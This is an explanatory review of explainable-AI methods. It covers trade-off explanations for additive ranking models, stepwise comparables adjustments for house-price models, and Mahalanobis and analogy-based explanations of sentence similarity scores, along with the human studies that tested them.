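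A list of attributes fixed in advance can also miss the real reason. *RewardExplainer* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that testing every attribute separately takes a lot of computation. Its method starts from concrete differences between higher-scoring and lower-scoring answers and generates an explanation in open-ended language. It then tests the explanation by adding the feature it describes to see whether the score rises, and removing that feature to see whether the score falls.

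## Two candidates: explaining a ranking on several criteria

Suppose a medical school ranks students by multiplying each grade by a published weight and adding the results. Anyone can see how this model works. Because the score is additive, subtracting one student's contributions from another's gives the correct differences, as it did for additive loan scores. But a student might read all the numbers and still not see why they came second.

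In *Shedding Light on Explainability of Decisions Stemming from Additive Decision Models*, Ouerdane (2026) argues that rankings like this need explaining too, and proposes splitting each comparison into a few small trade-offs. Ouerdane, a researcher at the French engineering school CentraleSupélec, works on software that helps people choose between options using several criteria, such as the price, comfort and location of hotels.

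### Why a transparent score can be hard to use

The school's formula is an additive utility model:

U(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a)

Here a is an option, uᵢ(a) is its value on criterion i, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. Each term is one criterion's contribution to the total. In Ouerdane's example, the options are two students, X and Y, and the values are their grades in seven subjects.

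| Subject | Weight | X's grade | Y's grade | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 8 | 74 | 74 | 0 |
| Biology | 7 | 89 | 71 | +126 |
| Chemistry | 7 | 74 | 84 | −70 |
| Diagnosis | 6 | 81 | 91 | −60 |
| Epidemiology | 6 | 68 | 77 | −54 |
| Forensic pathology | 5 | 84 | 76 | +40 |
| Genetics | 6 | 79 | 73 | +36 |
| Weighted total | | 3,521 | 3,503 | +18 |

X wins by 18 points, which is 0.4 of a mark on the weighted average.

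The size of a contribution depends on where the scale starts. Ouerdane remarks that "0.7 on price" means nothing by itself, because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. In the student example, X's two largest contributions are biology, at 623, and anatomy, at 592, even though Y has the same anatomy grade. If the school counted biology marks from 50 instead of from 0, X's biology contribution would drop to 273, but the ranking would stay the same. The difference between the two students' biology contributions would still be 126, so differences are safer to report than contributions.

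Ouerdane also argues that, while the model adds up each student's points and then compares the totals, people compare the students directly, criterion by criterion, and think in terms of arguments for and against. Someone reading the table this way would notice that X is ahead in three subjects, behind in three and level in one, which the totals of 3,521 and 3,503 don't show.

Ouerdane supports this with Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people decide with limited information and limited ability to calculate, but offers no experimental evidence. The CD changer experiment by Hsee and colleagues partly fits the claim, but those machines differed in only two ways. Weighing three advantages against three disadvantages is harder, and Lipton offered no rule for that case.

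The column of weighted differences already shows why X ranks above Y, but the reader still has to combine six numbers, some positive and some negative.

### Splitting the result into trade-offs

Ouerdane calls the criteria on which X is ahead "pros" and those on which X is behind "cons". The simplest trade-off, a preference swap, weighs one pro against one con. For example, all else being equal, scoring 89 instead of 71 in biology is worth more than scoring 91 instead of 81 in diagnosis (126 points against 60).

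A covering explanation is a set of trade-offs that together deal with every con. Each con appears in exactly one trade-off, no pro appears twice, and the pros in each trade-off must outweigh the cons. Some pros may be left over. For the two students, two trade-offs are enough:

- Biology (126) outweighs diagnosis and epidemiology together (60 + 54 = 114).
- Forensic pathology and genetics together (40 + 36 = 76) outweigh chemistry (70).

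X gains 12 points from the first and 6 from the second, which makes up the lead of 18.

We can see why this proves the result by considering a third student, Z, who has X's grades in biology, diagnosis and epidemiology and Y's grades in everything else. Z scores 3,503 + 126 − 114 = 3,515, so Z beats Y. Replacing the rest of Z's grades with X's adds 76 and subtracts 70, which gives X's score of 3,521. So X beats Z, Z beats Y, and each comparison involves only three subjects. The other subjects can be ignored in each comparison because the two students have the same grades in them, so an additive model adds the same amount to both scores. Ignoring shared values would not be safe with the loan formula that multiplied income by years of employment.

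The method allows one pro against one con, one pro against several cons, or several pros against one con, but not two against two. Ouerdane (2022) gives an awkward example of two against two, in which free breakfast and wifi are preferable to a swimming pool and a location near the city centre. To judge that, a reader has to add up both sides before comparing them, which is work the explanation is supposed to remove. In the 2026 talk, Ouerdane rates the demand on the reader as light for one against one (a swap), moderate for one against several and high for two against two. Ouerdane bases these ratings on the number of criteria on each side, not on observing people as they read the explanations.

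The students' case needs both of the moderate kinds. Forensic pathology and genetics are each worth less than the smallest con, so neither alone can outweigh a con. Biology can outweigh two cons but not three.

In a second, equally short covering explanation, biology outweighs chemistry and epidemiology (126 against 124), and forensic pathology and genetics outweigh diagnosis (76 against 60). The school could therefore correctly tell Y either that biology made up for X's weaker diagnosis grade or that forensic pathology and genetics did. The model itself doesn't pair subjects. The trade-offs are a faithful way to check the result, but the explainer adds the pairing, and Y could easily mistake it for the school's reasoning.

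### How a program finds the trade-offs

Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues introduced preference swaps in *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015; journal version 2017). They adapted a decision technique called even swaps, in which a person comparing two options changes two attributes of an option at a time. Each change must leave the option exactly as attractive as before, and the process ends when one option is at least as good as the other on every attribute. With preference swaps, each option in the sequence only has to be less attractive than the one before, and a program can build the sequence without asking the person further questions.

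One-for-one swaps are easy to compute. The program sorts the pros and the cons from largest to smallest and pairs them off in order. If any con is larger than the pro it is paired with, no other pairing will work either. For the students, biology (126) is larger than chemistry (70), but forensic pathology (40) is smaller than diagnosis (60), so the program can stop there.

Finding an explanation is much harder when one pro can cover a bundle of cons. Each pro is then like a box with a fixed capacity, and the cons are items to pack. Whether they all fit depends on which items go in which box, and the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly. Ouerdane reports that finding a covering explanation is NP-complete as soon as a trade-off can have two criteria on one side. This means that a proposed explanation can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.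 The proof shows that a fast method would also solve a problem known to be hard, sorting numbers into groups of three with equal sums.

In practice, the difficulty hardly matters at this scale. Manuel Amoussou, Ouerdane and colleagues published the full method in 2026 as *Designing and computing explanations for comparisons inferred from an additive value model*. They turn the search into an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, with a yes/no variable for each possible pairing of a pro with a con. Existing software then searches for the explanation with the fewest trade-offs. In the tests Ouerdane presents, with up to 40 criteria, the search took less than half a second.

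The larger limitation is that some comparisons have no covering explanation. With both kinds of bundle allowed, the method explained more than 90% of comparisons in synthetic data, and the share appeared to approach 100% as the number of criteria grew. It explained more than 99% of comparisons made by a model trained on real data about breast tumours. The results are weakest when there are few criteria. In 2022 Ouerdane put the share of comparisons explained with six criteria at more than three in four, whatever the weights.

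A comparison can go unexplained even when one option wins comfortably. In an example from *Explication de recommandations issues d’un modèle additif* (Amoussou, Belahcene and colleagues, 2023), one option has two features worth 126 and 41, and the other has two worth 77 and 52. The first wins by 167 to 129, but 126 falls just short of covering both 77 and 52, and 41 can't cover either. The only trade-off that works is the whole comparison, two against two. *Step-wise Explanations for the Additive Model* describes this as the downside of insisting on simple steps.

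When a comparison doesn't split, a third option can sometimes help. Amoussou and colleagues are explaining why one option is the best on a list, so they can link the options in a tree where each link is a comparison that does split. In their example, both options also have a feature worth 37, and the list includes a third option with features worth 77, 59 and 52. The winner beats the third option in two allowed trade-offs (126 against 59 + 52, and 41 + 37 against 77). The third option beats the original rival by a single swap, 59 against 37. The drawback is that the explanation involves a third option the reader didn't ask about.

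### Trade-offs in a prediction

The tumour model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the sum into a probability. The conversion never changes the order of two cases, so covering explanations apply to the model directly. Ouerdane's example compares two tissue samples on nine measurements, each scored from 1 to 10. In the first of three trade-offs, a lead of five points on bare nuclei outweighs deficits of six points on uniformity of cell size, three on marginal adhesion and one on the size of single epithelial cells. With the model's weights, the lead contributes 1.76 and the deficits total about 1.62.

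A traveller can check a statement about hotels by asking themselves whether they would give up breakfast for a swimming pool. A patient can't check this statement the same way, because they have no preferences about bare nuclei, and even a pathologist would have to think about how strongly each measurement indicates cancer. So a trade-off that counts as self-evident when it describes the reader's own preferences may be no easier to accept than a table of weights when it describes a prediction.

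The example also seems to mislabel the outcome. Ouerdane says the model predicts malignancy and gives every measurement a positive weight, but describes the sample with the higher weighted sum as more likely to be benign. The arithmetic in all three trade-offs is correct under either label, so a reader who checked it would not find the mistake.

### Compared with full disclosure and a counterfactual

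The school could instead give Y the complete calculation. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* suggests that future rules in finance could require this kind of disclosure by making firms share their models' coefficients. Ouerdane points out that the calculation can be shortened by leaving out criteria on which the options score equally, then totalling the advantages and disadvantages separately. X leads Y by a total of 202 points in three subjects and trails by 184 in three others.

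That summary fits in one sentence, and two trade-offs may not be easier to follow. It also includes weights, which Ouerdane wants to keep out of explanations because people don't use them to express preferences. But leaving them out can make a correct trade-off look wrong. Without weights, Y would read that an 18-mark lead in biology makes up for being 10 marks behind in diagnosis and 9 behind in epidemiology, and could reasonably object that 10 and 9 make 19. The trade-off holds only because biology has a weight of 7 and the other two subjects have a weight of 6.

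A minimal counterfactual gives the smallest change that would reverse the result. Y needed more than 18 extra points, and anatomy has a weight of 8, so Y would have won with 77 in anatomy instead of 74. Three more marks in biology or chemistry would also have been enough. This is helpful if Y wants to know how close the result was or what to revise. But the anatomy change is an odd explanation of why X won, because both students had the same grade in anatomy, so it contributed nothing to the gap. Similarly, in Ouerdane's illustration of a counterfactual, the losing option would have won if it had met a criterion that neither option met.

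Ouerdane also considers listing a minimal set of advantages sufficient for the win. Here the set would include all three of X's stronger subjects, because removing even the smallest advantage, the 36 points from genetics, would erase X's lead of 18. Y would learn nothing new from this list, since the grades already show which subjects X is stronger in.

Trade-offs have a clearer advantage when there is no single set of weights to disclose. Decision software often has data on only a few of a person's choices, and many sets of weights would fit them. Belahcene and colleagues designed preference swaps for this situation, and they require each swap to hold under every set of weights that fits those choices.

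In one of Ouerdane's examples, the software recommends hotel G over hotel D. G has wifi and a pool but charges a high tourist tax and serves no breakfast. D has a low tax and breakfast but no wifi or pool, and the hotels are otherwise the same. The traveller has never compared these two, but three earlier choices settle the matter:

1. The traveller preferred G to a hotel that differed only in having a low tax and no wifi. So wifi is worth at least as much to them as a low tax.
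2. They preferred a low tax and a pool to a central location and a sports hall.
3. They preferred a central location and a sports hall to a low tax and breakfast.

Together, the second and third choices rank a low tax and a pool above a low tax and breakfast. Both pairs include the low tax, so a pool is worth at least as much as breakfast. The software can now explain its recommendation in two swaps, wifi over a low tax and a pool over breakfast, without using numbers. Belahcene and colleagues showed that such sequences stay short when every criterion has only two levels, as here, but can be any length in general.

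Sometimes the earlier choices guarantee a recommendation but not the swaps needed to explain it. Ouerdane's software can then offer a swap that fits some of the possible weights, worded as a guess that "you might prefer being close to the city" to having breakfast. This gives the traveller much more to disagree with than a total score does, and any disagreement provides information about their preferences. Ouerdane thinks the software and the traveller should interact this way because preferences have no correct answer for the software to discover, and either the traveller's judgment or the software's may need revising.

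### Evidence from people

Ouerdane acknowledged in 2022 that this research had not included experiments with people. It had estimated how difficult an explanation was from stand-ins such as its length or number of premises, and how to evaluate such systems in use remained "largely open". The tests in the 2026 talk measured computing time, length and the share of comparisons explained. There seems to be no published test of whether people understand covering explanations better than a table of scores, so the claim that these explanations are easy to use is supported only by argument.

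The nearest evidence comes from a 2021 study that Ouerdane ran with Jean-Philippe Poli on a different kind of explanation, sentences describing why a program had labelled parts of an image. Forty people, half of them medical staff, rated the sentences on a 17-item questionnaire. They cared a great deal about conciseness, and the order of the items in an explanation also seemed to matter. This supports keeping explanations short, but one-for-one swaps need a separate swap for every con, so a comparison on 40 criteria could need 20 swaps.

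The result of a proper test would probably depend on the task. Forward simulation would favour disclosure, since anyone with the seven weights can calculate a third student's score, while someone who knows only that biology outweighed diagnosis and epidemiology cannot. Trade-offs might do better if the experimenter asked people to find the judgement they disagreed with. Y could well have an opinion about whether biology should count for more than diagnosis in a medical degree, though Y may have none about 3,521 against 3,503.

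## A house price explained by comparable houses

Property appraisers also explain one case by comparing it with another, but they assign a dollar value to each difference. They find a few similar houses that sold recently, known as comparables, and adjust each sale price for the differences between that house and the target house. Suppose a comparable sold for $500,000 and has a garage worth $15,000, while the target has none. The comparable's adjusted price is then $485,000. The appraiser combines the adjusted prices into a single estimate of the target's value.

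*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to explain an AI model's valuations. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) It derives the adjustments by following the model's predictions in small steps from the comparable to the target.

### How appraisers adjust a price

For these comparisons, Fannie Mae, a US government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, requires at least three completed sales of houses with similar plots, room counts, floor areas, styles and conditions (*Comparable Sales*, 2025). The sales should normally be from the past 12 months. A sale from nine months ago may be a better choice than one from last month if the more recent sale would need several adjustments.

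Fannie Mae's *Adjustments to Comparable Sales* (2025) sets no limit on the size of an adjustment, but it must reflect how buyers in that market respond to the difference between the houses. An appraiser can't use a $20-per-square-foot rule of thumb if market analysis indicates $100. The final value must lie within the range of the adjusted prices, and the appraiser must explain why some sales got more weight than others.

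The result is a table of alignable differences, the kind that people find most easily. If two houses have the same number of bathrooms, the adjustment for bathrooms is zero.

Appraisers often disagree about the facts that go into the table. *The Architecture of Trust* (Teikari, Jarrell and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Eriksen and colleagues of 8,531 properties that different appraisers had valued within a few months of each other. The appraisers agreed on a property's condition only 32.3% of the time and on its design quality 26.2% of the time, although they were using standard rating scales. Their figures for living area differed by more than 100 square feet in a quarter of cases. The paper also describes research by Fannie Mae suggesting that appraisers who know the agreed sale price tend to confirm it. An appraiser may therefore have settled on the value before working out the adjustments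 in the table.

### Following the model from one house to another

A fixed rate per square foot works well for similar houses but can be inaccurate for very different ones, because an extra 500 square feet may add more to a small house's price than to a large one's. Stepwise adjustment, which Zhang and colleagues call "trace adjustment", lets the rate vary from step to step. It creates a series of hypothetical houses, each closer to the target than the last, and records how the price changes at each step.

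A program fits this path to the model's predictions as a chain of straight segments. It starts with a rough path and repeatedly alters it to reduce a total penalty:

L = λ_F L_F + λ_S L_S + λ_D L_D + λ_M L_M + λ_E L_E

Each L on the right measures how badly the path violates one of five desired properties, and each λ is the weight of that property:

- Faithfulness (F): the price at each point on the path should match the model's prediction for that hypothetical house.
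- Sparsity (S): few attributes should change in any one step.
- Disjointness (D): each attribute should change only once along the path.
- Monotonicity (M): the attributes and the price should not reverse direction.
- Evenness (E): the steps should change the price by similar amounts.

The last four properties make the path easier to read but usually weaken the first. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weights on these four, the explanations moved further from the model's predictions. They chose weights of 10 for sparsity and disjointness and 1 for the rest. The weight on monotonicity had almost no effect on the number of reversals.

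The main example uses a comparable house that sold for $600,000. It has the same number of bathrooms, construction grade and age as the target house, so only three attributes need adjusting. Prices are in thousands of dollars.

| Attribute | Comparable | Target | Adjustment | Price so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price | | | | 600.0 |
| Living area (square feet) | 1,180 | 910 | −76.8 | 523.2 |
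| Condition (from 2 to 5) | 3 | 4 | +2.8 | 525.9 |
| Distance to downtown (miles) | 2.39 | 2.34 | +44.8 | 570.7 |

The figures are rounded, so some are off by 0.1. The price falls and then rises, and the steps are very uneven, so this path satisfies sparsity and disjointness much better than monotonicity and evenness. A second comparable sold for $710,000 and has an adjusted price of $662,300. The program weights the two houses by their similarity to the target, at 46% and 54%, and estimates a price of $620,200.

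A path uses one order of changes, while Shapley values with the comparable as the baseline average over every order. Each step on a faithful path therefore describes a specific change to a specific house, which readers are less likely to misinterpret than an average. But a different order could give different amounts, and the reader sees only the order the program selected.

### How well the example matches the model

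The model predicted $554,400 for the first comparable and $504,600 for the target, a drop of $49,800. If the path followed the model exactly, the three adjustments would add up to the same drop, but they add up to only about $29,200. For the second comparable, the model's predictions drop by $125,400 and the adjustments add up to a drop of $47,700. In another example from the same paper, the adjustments are too large, totaling −$155,400 for a drop of $120,000. These examples show how loosely a path can fit the model, but they come from the study's instructions and test screens and may not be typical.

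The path starts from the comparable's actual sale price, not from the model's prediction. This probably improves the valuation, because the model underestimated the first comparable by 7.6%, and if it makes a similar error on the target, starting from the real price corrects for it. But the final estimate of $620,200 is $115,600 higher than the model's prediction for the target. A seller who asked why the model predicted $504,600 would get a table that leads to a different number. The model's prediction is also below both adjusted prices, so an appraiser following Fannie Mae's rule could not have reported it as the value.

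The adjustment for distance looks strange too. Being 0.05 miles (about 80 metres) closer to downtown adds $44,800, or roughly $900,000 per mile. In the other example, being 4.5 miles further away subtracts $131,500, or about $29,000 per mile. The difference may arise because Zhang and colleagues converted each house's coordinates into a single distance from downtown, so the model may use distance as a rough proxy for neighbourhood and change its prediction abruptly at certain distances. Someone checking the model would want to know about such a jump. But a buyer might wrongly conclude that being 80 metres closer is worth $44,800, when an appraiser would need market evidence to support that figure.

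### Four explanations compared

Zhang and colleagues compared stepwise adjustment with three simpler explanations. The first showed only the comparables and averaged their sale prices, giving more weight to the more similar houses. The second fitted a linear regression to the comparables and showed the weight of each attribute. The third used LIME to find a fixed rate for each attribute near each comparable, then adjusted the sale price at those rates.

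They first compared the four without human participants, using a model trained on house sales in King County, which includes Seattle. The model used six attributes, and its predictions were wrong by $107,800 on average. Stepwise adjustment came closest to both the true prices and the model's predictions, and its adjusted prices were the closest together. Adjustment at LIME's fixed rates came second. Linear regression did about as badly as the unadjusted comparables. The estimates improved as the number of comparables rose from one to eight and as the comparables became more similar to the target. Stepwise adjustment also did best on salaries, energy use, drug sensitivity and crop yields.

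The main experiment had 330 participants, recruited online. Each person saw one type of explanation and worked on either house prices or salaries, with between one and four comparables per case. They first did four practice cases with feedback. For each case after that, they gave a range they were 90% confident contained the true value. Zhang and colleagues took the midpoint of the range as the person's estimate and its width as a measure of their uncertainty. Participants earned a bonus of 10p for each range that was correct and narrow, and the median bonus was 60p.

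People who saw stepwise adjustments made smaller errors than the other groups (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008). They also did better on a combined measure that rewards a narrow range only if the true value is near its middle. The other three groups were about equal. Zhang and colleagues had expected adjustments at LIME's fixed rates to help at least somewhat, but people who saw them did no better than people who saw comparables without adjustments. The results for salaries followed the same pattern as those for house prices, but with larger errors.

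A second comparable reduced people's errors and narrowed their ranges. A third changed little, and a fourth increased their errors (p = 0.0014 compared with three). The calculated estimates kept improving with more comparables, so the most likely explanation is that four were too many for people to take in.

People in all groups mostly rated the explanations as helpful and easy to use, and the ratings barely differed between groups. The paper's summary of results lists stepwise adjustment as the most helpful, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.04, against a threshold of 0.005 that Zhang and colleagues had set to allow for multiple comparisons). People rated the detailed steps slightly less helpful and harder to use than the other parts of the explanation, though these differences were not significant either. So asking people which explanation they found helpful would not have identified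 the one that improved their estimates.

It is less clear that people who saw the steps understood the model better. Every group's screen included a calculated estimate of the target's value, and the one from stepwise adjustment was the most accurate. Participants could have done well just by choosing a range around it. But the estimates from LIME's fixed rates were also better than those from bare comparables, and the people who saw them did not improve, which is some evidence against this explanation. Copying probably explains part of the result, but the experiment can't show how much. The spread of the prices on the screen also predicted the width of people's ranges far better than the type of explanation did, although the type of explanation still had an effect after controlling for the spread.

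### What users and appraisers said

Before the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues watched 25 university students think aloud while each used two or three of the explanations. With bare comparables, students often relied on the one or two most similar houses and ignored the rest. Some also looked at the model's mistakes. One noticed that the model had underestimated every comparable, and so guessed a higher price for the target than the model had. This reasoning is sensible, but it didn't work when the model had overestimated some comparables and underestimated others.

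Linear regression suited students with technical backgrounds, while others found the weights hard to interpret. Some weights were also implausible. One participant objected that a salary estimate depended heavily on education, even though it should hardly matter after 25 years of work. Adjustments to each comparable seemed more natural, especially to a participant from real estate who said the task resembled her daily work. But some students wanted to know where the amounts came from with LIME's fixed rates.

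The steps answered that question but made the table larger. Several students found the larger table overwhelming and usually kept the steps hidden. One was convinced by the adjusted prices after a few practice cases and then felt too lazy to open the table again. The steps he had seen led him to trust later adjustments without checking them, which may be reasonable if the tool is reliable.

Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five real estate professionals with three to seven years of valuation experience. The professionals liked changing one attribute at a time because it matches how they work and leaves less to compare at each step. They cared less about monotonicity, since real adjustments often go in both directions. One was happy for an attribute to change several times if its effect was not linear. Another suspected that a comparable needing a very large adjustment was too different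 to use.

The most serious objection came from an appraiser who pointed out that the hypothetical houses have no market price, so basing each adjustment on the one before could add uncertainty. Fannie Mae has a similar concern about invented comparables, and doesn't let appraisers create one by adding the price of vacant land to the price of a building. In defence of the method, every adjusted price is hypothetical. Nobody sold the first comparable with 910 square feet for $523,200, but an ordinary appraisal would include the same kind of figure.

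An appraiser is supposed to derive adjustments from sales, whereas the steps come from a model whose average error of $107,800 is larger than any adjustment in the example. Errors on similar houses may partly cancel out when one prediction is subtracted from another, so the model's adjustments could still be fairly accurate. Another of the appraisers wanted to use the hypothetical houses as extra reference points when real comparables were scarce. This would be a mistake, because the model supplies the prices of those houses, so they can't independently support its valuation.

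### Comparisons with no explanation

All four groups in the main experiment saw comparables, so the results don't show whether comparables are better than ordinary attributions or no explanation. Two other experiments on house prices compared attributions with no explanation. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), 421 people guessed the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, then revised their guesses after seeing a model's predictions. For a model that could use information people found hard to interpret, the predictions reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points without an explanation and 5.88 with SHAP values. Highlighting the features on which the model had information that people's guesses lacked raised the reduction to 6.94 points.

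Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, randomly assigned 236 people to see no explanation, SHAP scores or one of two kinds of counterfactual. The counterfactuals showed how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at 50,000 less, as either a single set of changes or a range for each feature. People saw the model's valuation and estimated the true price. Only those who saw ranges did significantly better than those with no explanation. The differences between the three types of explanation were not significant, although Röber and colleagues describe the result as clear superiority for ranges.

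In the next task, a forward simulation, people saw a new house without the model's valuation and estimated both its true price and the model's prediction. The comparables experiment had no such task. No explanation significantly improved either estimate, even though participants had already seen 20 valuations and received feedback after each new case. Comparables might do better, because they show what the model does when a particular house changes. To test this, an experimenter could show people the steps from one sold house to a target, change the target's living area, and ask them to predict the model's new price.

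## Two sentences: explaining a similarity score

A similarity model takes two inputs, such as two sentences, two patients' records, or a search query and a document, and returns one number for how alike they are. Models of loans, rankings and house prices instead score one thing at a time, and people compare the scores afterwards. Most similarity models compare the inputs' embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent them.

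One way to explain a similarity score is to join the two sentences end to end and run LIME on them as a single input. Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, argue that this works badly and propose two alternatives. One explains the model's distance with a simpler distance, and the other explains a pair of sentences by showing analogous pairs.

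### Why a linear explanation fails

Suppose a model compares two items on one feature, with values x and y, and calculates their distance as d = (x − y)². At x = 3 and y = 1, the distance is 4. A small increase in x raises it at a rate of 4, and a small increase in y lowers it at the same rate, so the linear approximation is:

d ≈ 4 + 4Δx − 4Δy

This approximation is accurate for small changes. But if y goes up by 4, it gives a distance of −12, which is impossible. The true value is (3 − 5)² = 4. Raising y brings the items closer only until y reaches x, and a linear formula can't represent that turning point.

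The problem is worse when the inputs are identical. If x and y are both 3, both rates are zero, so the approximation implies that the distance would stay at zero however much either value changed.

LIME deletes words instead of making small changes, but it has a similar problem. Suppose two identical sentences both contain "keyboard", and deleting the word from either one adds 0.3 to the distance. Deleting it from both adds nothing, because the sentences still match. LIME's linear model has to add the two effects, so if it is right about each deletion alone, it predicts 0.6 for deleting both.

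Shapley values allow for interactions but still give each input a separate number. With a baseline where both values are zero, x = 3 gets +6 and y = 1 gets −2. These add up to 4, but a reader couldn't tell from them that only the gap between x and y matters. Using the second item as the baseline helps here, as it did for the loan applicants. If both values start at 1, the change in x accounts for the whole distance. This is harder with sentences, because their words don't pair up the way two applicants' incomes or years of employment do.

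### Explaining a distance with a simpler distance

Ramamurthy and colleagues keep most of LIME's procedure but replace the linear model with a Mahalanobis distance, a standard formula that gives weights to features and to pairs of features:

d(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀ A (x − y) = Σⱼ Σₖ (xⱼ − yⱼ) Aⱼₖ (xₖ − yₖ)

Here x and y are rows of ones and zeros that record which words each sentence contains, and A is a table with a row and a column for every word. A program deletes words at random, runs the altered pairs through the black box, and finds the table that best reproduces the resulting distances. It considers only tables that cannot produce a negative distance (positive semidefinite matrices). Identical sentences always get a distance of zero, and in the one-feature example, A = 1 gives the correct distance in every case.

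One of their examples compares "A man is playing a harp" with "A man is playing a keyboard". The black box, Google's universal sentence encoder, put these 0.38 apart on a scale where 0 means identical. The shared words cancel out, which leaves:

d = A(harp, harp) + A(keyboard, keyboard) − 2A(harp, keyboard)

The first two terms, from the diagonal of the table, increase the distance because each word appears in only one sentence. The last term, from off the diagonal, reduces the distance because one word has replaced the other. With invented values of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.10, the distance is 0.30 + 0.28 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.38. Ramamurthy and colleagues suggest that the reduction occurs because harps and keyboards are both musical instruments. They also tested a simpler version with only the diagonal terms, which cannot represent a substitution.

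The word lists ignore word order. The black box gave "A boy is at school taking a test" and "The boy is taking a test at school" a distance of 0.111. Ignoring capitalization, "the" is the only word that appears in just one of the sentences, so the formula would have to attribute the whole distance to it.

On a standard set of sentence pairs, the full table reproduced the black box's distance with an average error of 0.001, compared with 0.077 for the diagonal version and 0.169 for LIME. The 0.001 is less impressive than it looks, because the program fitted each explanation to only 10 altered pairs, and even the harp example has 21 separate entries in its table. A harder test applied each explanation to the most similar other pair in the data, and the errors rose to 0.245 for the full table, 0.257 for the diagonal version and 0.462 for LIME. Both Mahalanobis versions still did much better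 than LIME, but their errors of about a quarter of the scale are too large for someone to rely on one pair's explanation when judging another.

### Explaining a pair with other pairs

The second alternative uses analogies, which are other pairs of sentences related in a similar way. For two sentences about foreign logging companies, one of which also mentions a dolphin scheme, the method found two sentences about Singapore's trade with the United States, one of which adds that Singapore is a small city-state. In both pairs, the sentences make much the same statement but one gives extra context, and the black box gives the pairs similar distances (0.19 and 0.21). The pairs have completely different topics, which suggests that topic isn't the reason for the score.

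To choose analogies z₁ to zₖ for a pair x, a program looks for a low value of:

Σ (d(zᵢ) − d(x))² + λ₁ Σ G(zᵢ, x) − λ₂ Σ Σ δ²(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The first term penalises candidate pairs whose distance differs from that of x, the pair being explained. G measures how poorly the relations in the two pairs match. To calculate it, the program finds the direction from one sentence to the other in an embedding space for each pair, then compares the two directions. The last term rewards analogies that differ from one another. Searching for the best possible set was too slow, so the program adds one pair at a time.

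Ramamurthy and colleagues tested the formula by removing each term in turn. Their example was a pair of sentences about men and boys playing soccer on a beach, which the black box rated 0.111 apart. With the full formula, the program chose a pair about people and children making snow angels, rated 0.104 apart. Without the first term, its choices included a pair about a man aiming a gun and a boy playing with a toy phone, rated 0.726 apart. Without the second term, they included two sentences about a sale of Apple servers. Without the third, the program chose the same pair twice, once with the sentences in reverse order.

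The analogies for the harp and keyboard were less convincing. The best paired a man playing hackysack with another playing a keyboard, at 0.40. The others were "Women are running" with "Two women are running", at 0.19, and two sentences about cricket, at 0.59. The average of the three is 0.39, which is almost exactly right, although two of them are far off. The researchers measure the faithfulness of analogies by this average, so their measure can miss such errors.

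### What 41 people could predict

Researchers rarely test explanation methods with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found that 128 (0.7%) included a human study. Ramamurthy and colleagues did run a human study, a forward simulation with 41 participants, most of whom worked in data science, engineering or business analytics.

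Participants saw 10 pairs of sentences, each with three different explanations, for 30 questions in all. They had to predict whether the black box would rate the pair as similar (a distance up to 0.25), somewhat similar (up to 0.75) or dissimilar. The study covered five methods:

- the full Mahalanobis table
- its diagonal version
- analogies chosen with the full formula
- analogies chosen only for having a similar relation
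- ProtoDash, an existing method that picks representative examples, which the researchers combined into pairs

People were right more than 80% of the time with analogies chosen by the full formula. Ramamurthy and colleagues give the other accuracies only in a bar chart, but people were slightly less accurate with the full table, a difference that was not significant. Both methods did significantly better than ProtoDash and the diagonal version (p < 0.0001 for each). The diagonal version was weakest on short sentences, while analogies chosen only by relation were weakest on long ones.

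The result for the full table is hard to interpret because the explanations stated a similarity category that participants could copy. For the harp and keyboard sentences, participants read that the two appeared somewhat similar and that "keyboard" and "harp" were the most important differences. Several said afterwards that they had copied the stated category. If most people did this, the study mainly measured how often that category was correct. Participants also never saw the table, only a few words with high totals, so the study doesn't show that people understand substitution terms. Some of the words were poor clues. For example, one explanation gave "man", "woman" and "some" as the main differences between a sentence about a woman swimming underwater and one about a man slicing carrots.

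People saw the black box's category for each analogous pair, but not for the pair in question. Ramamurthy and colleagues checked whether people were simply choosing the most common category, and calculated that this strategy would be right only 40% of the time. That figure seems to cover all three methods that used example pairs. The strategy probably worked better with the full formula's analogies, since the program chose them partly for having the right distance.

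Each method appeared with only about six of the 10 sentence pairs, so some methods may have had easier pairs than others. People can often guess how similar two short sentences are without an explanation, but the study had no group without explanations for comparison. The researchers also left out LIME because it gives a word separate coefficients in each sentence, and they saw no principled way to combine these into one importance score. They compared LIME with the other methods only on faithfulness, so the study can't show that people do better with these methods than with ordinary attributions.

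Some participants found the analogies more informative and reliable than a list of words. Others preferred the shorter word lists and struggled to see how long analogies related to the original sentences. A couple wanted both. This early result is encouraging for analogies, but it is small.

### Scores for pairs of words

Most later research has kept the idea that a similarity score depends on combinations of features. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) explain that scores for individual features aren't enough because a similarity model multiplies the two embeddings together. Shapley values split such a combination between the features, as they did with the loan formula, but an explanation can also report the combination itself.

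*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) presents a way to explain the similarity score a model gives two sentences. The method moves each sentence in small steps from a blank input to the actual text and records how each word affects the embedding. It then combines the two records into a table that scores every pair of words, one from each sentence. These scores add up to the model's similarity score. In one example, the table correctly links "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other.

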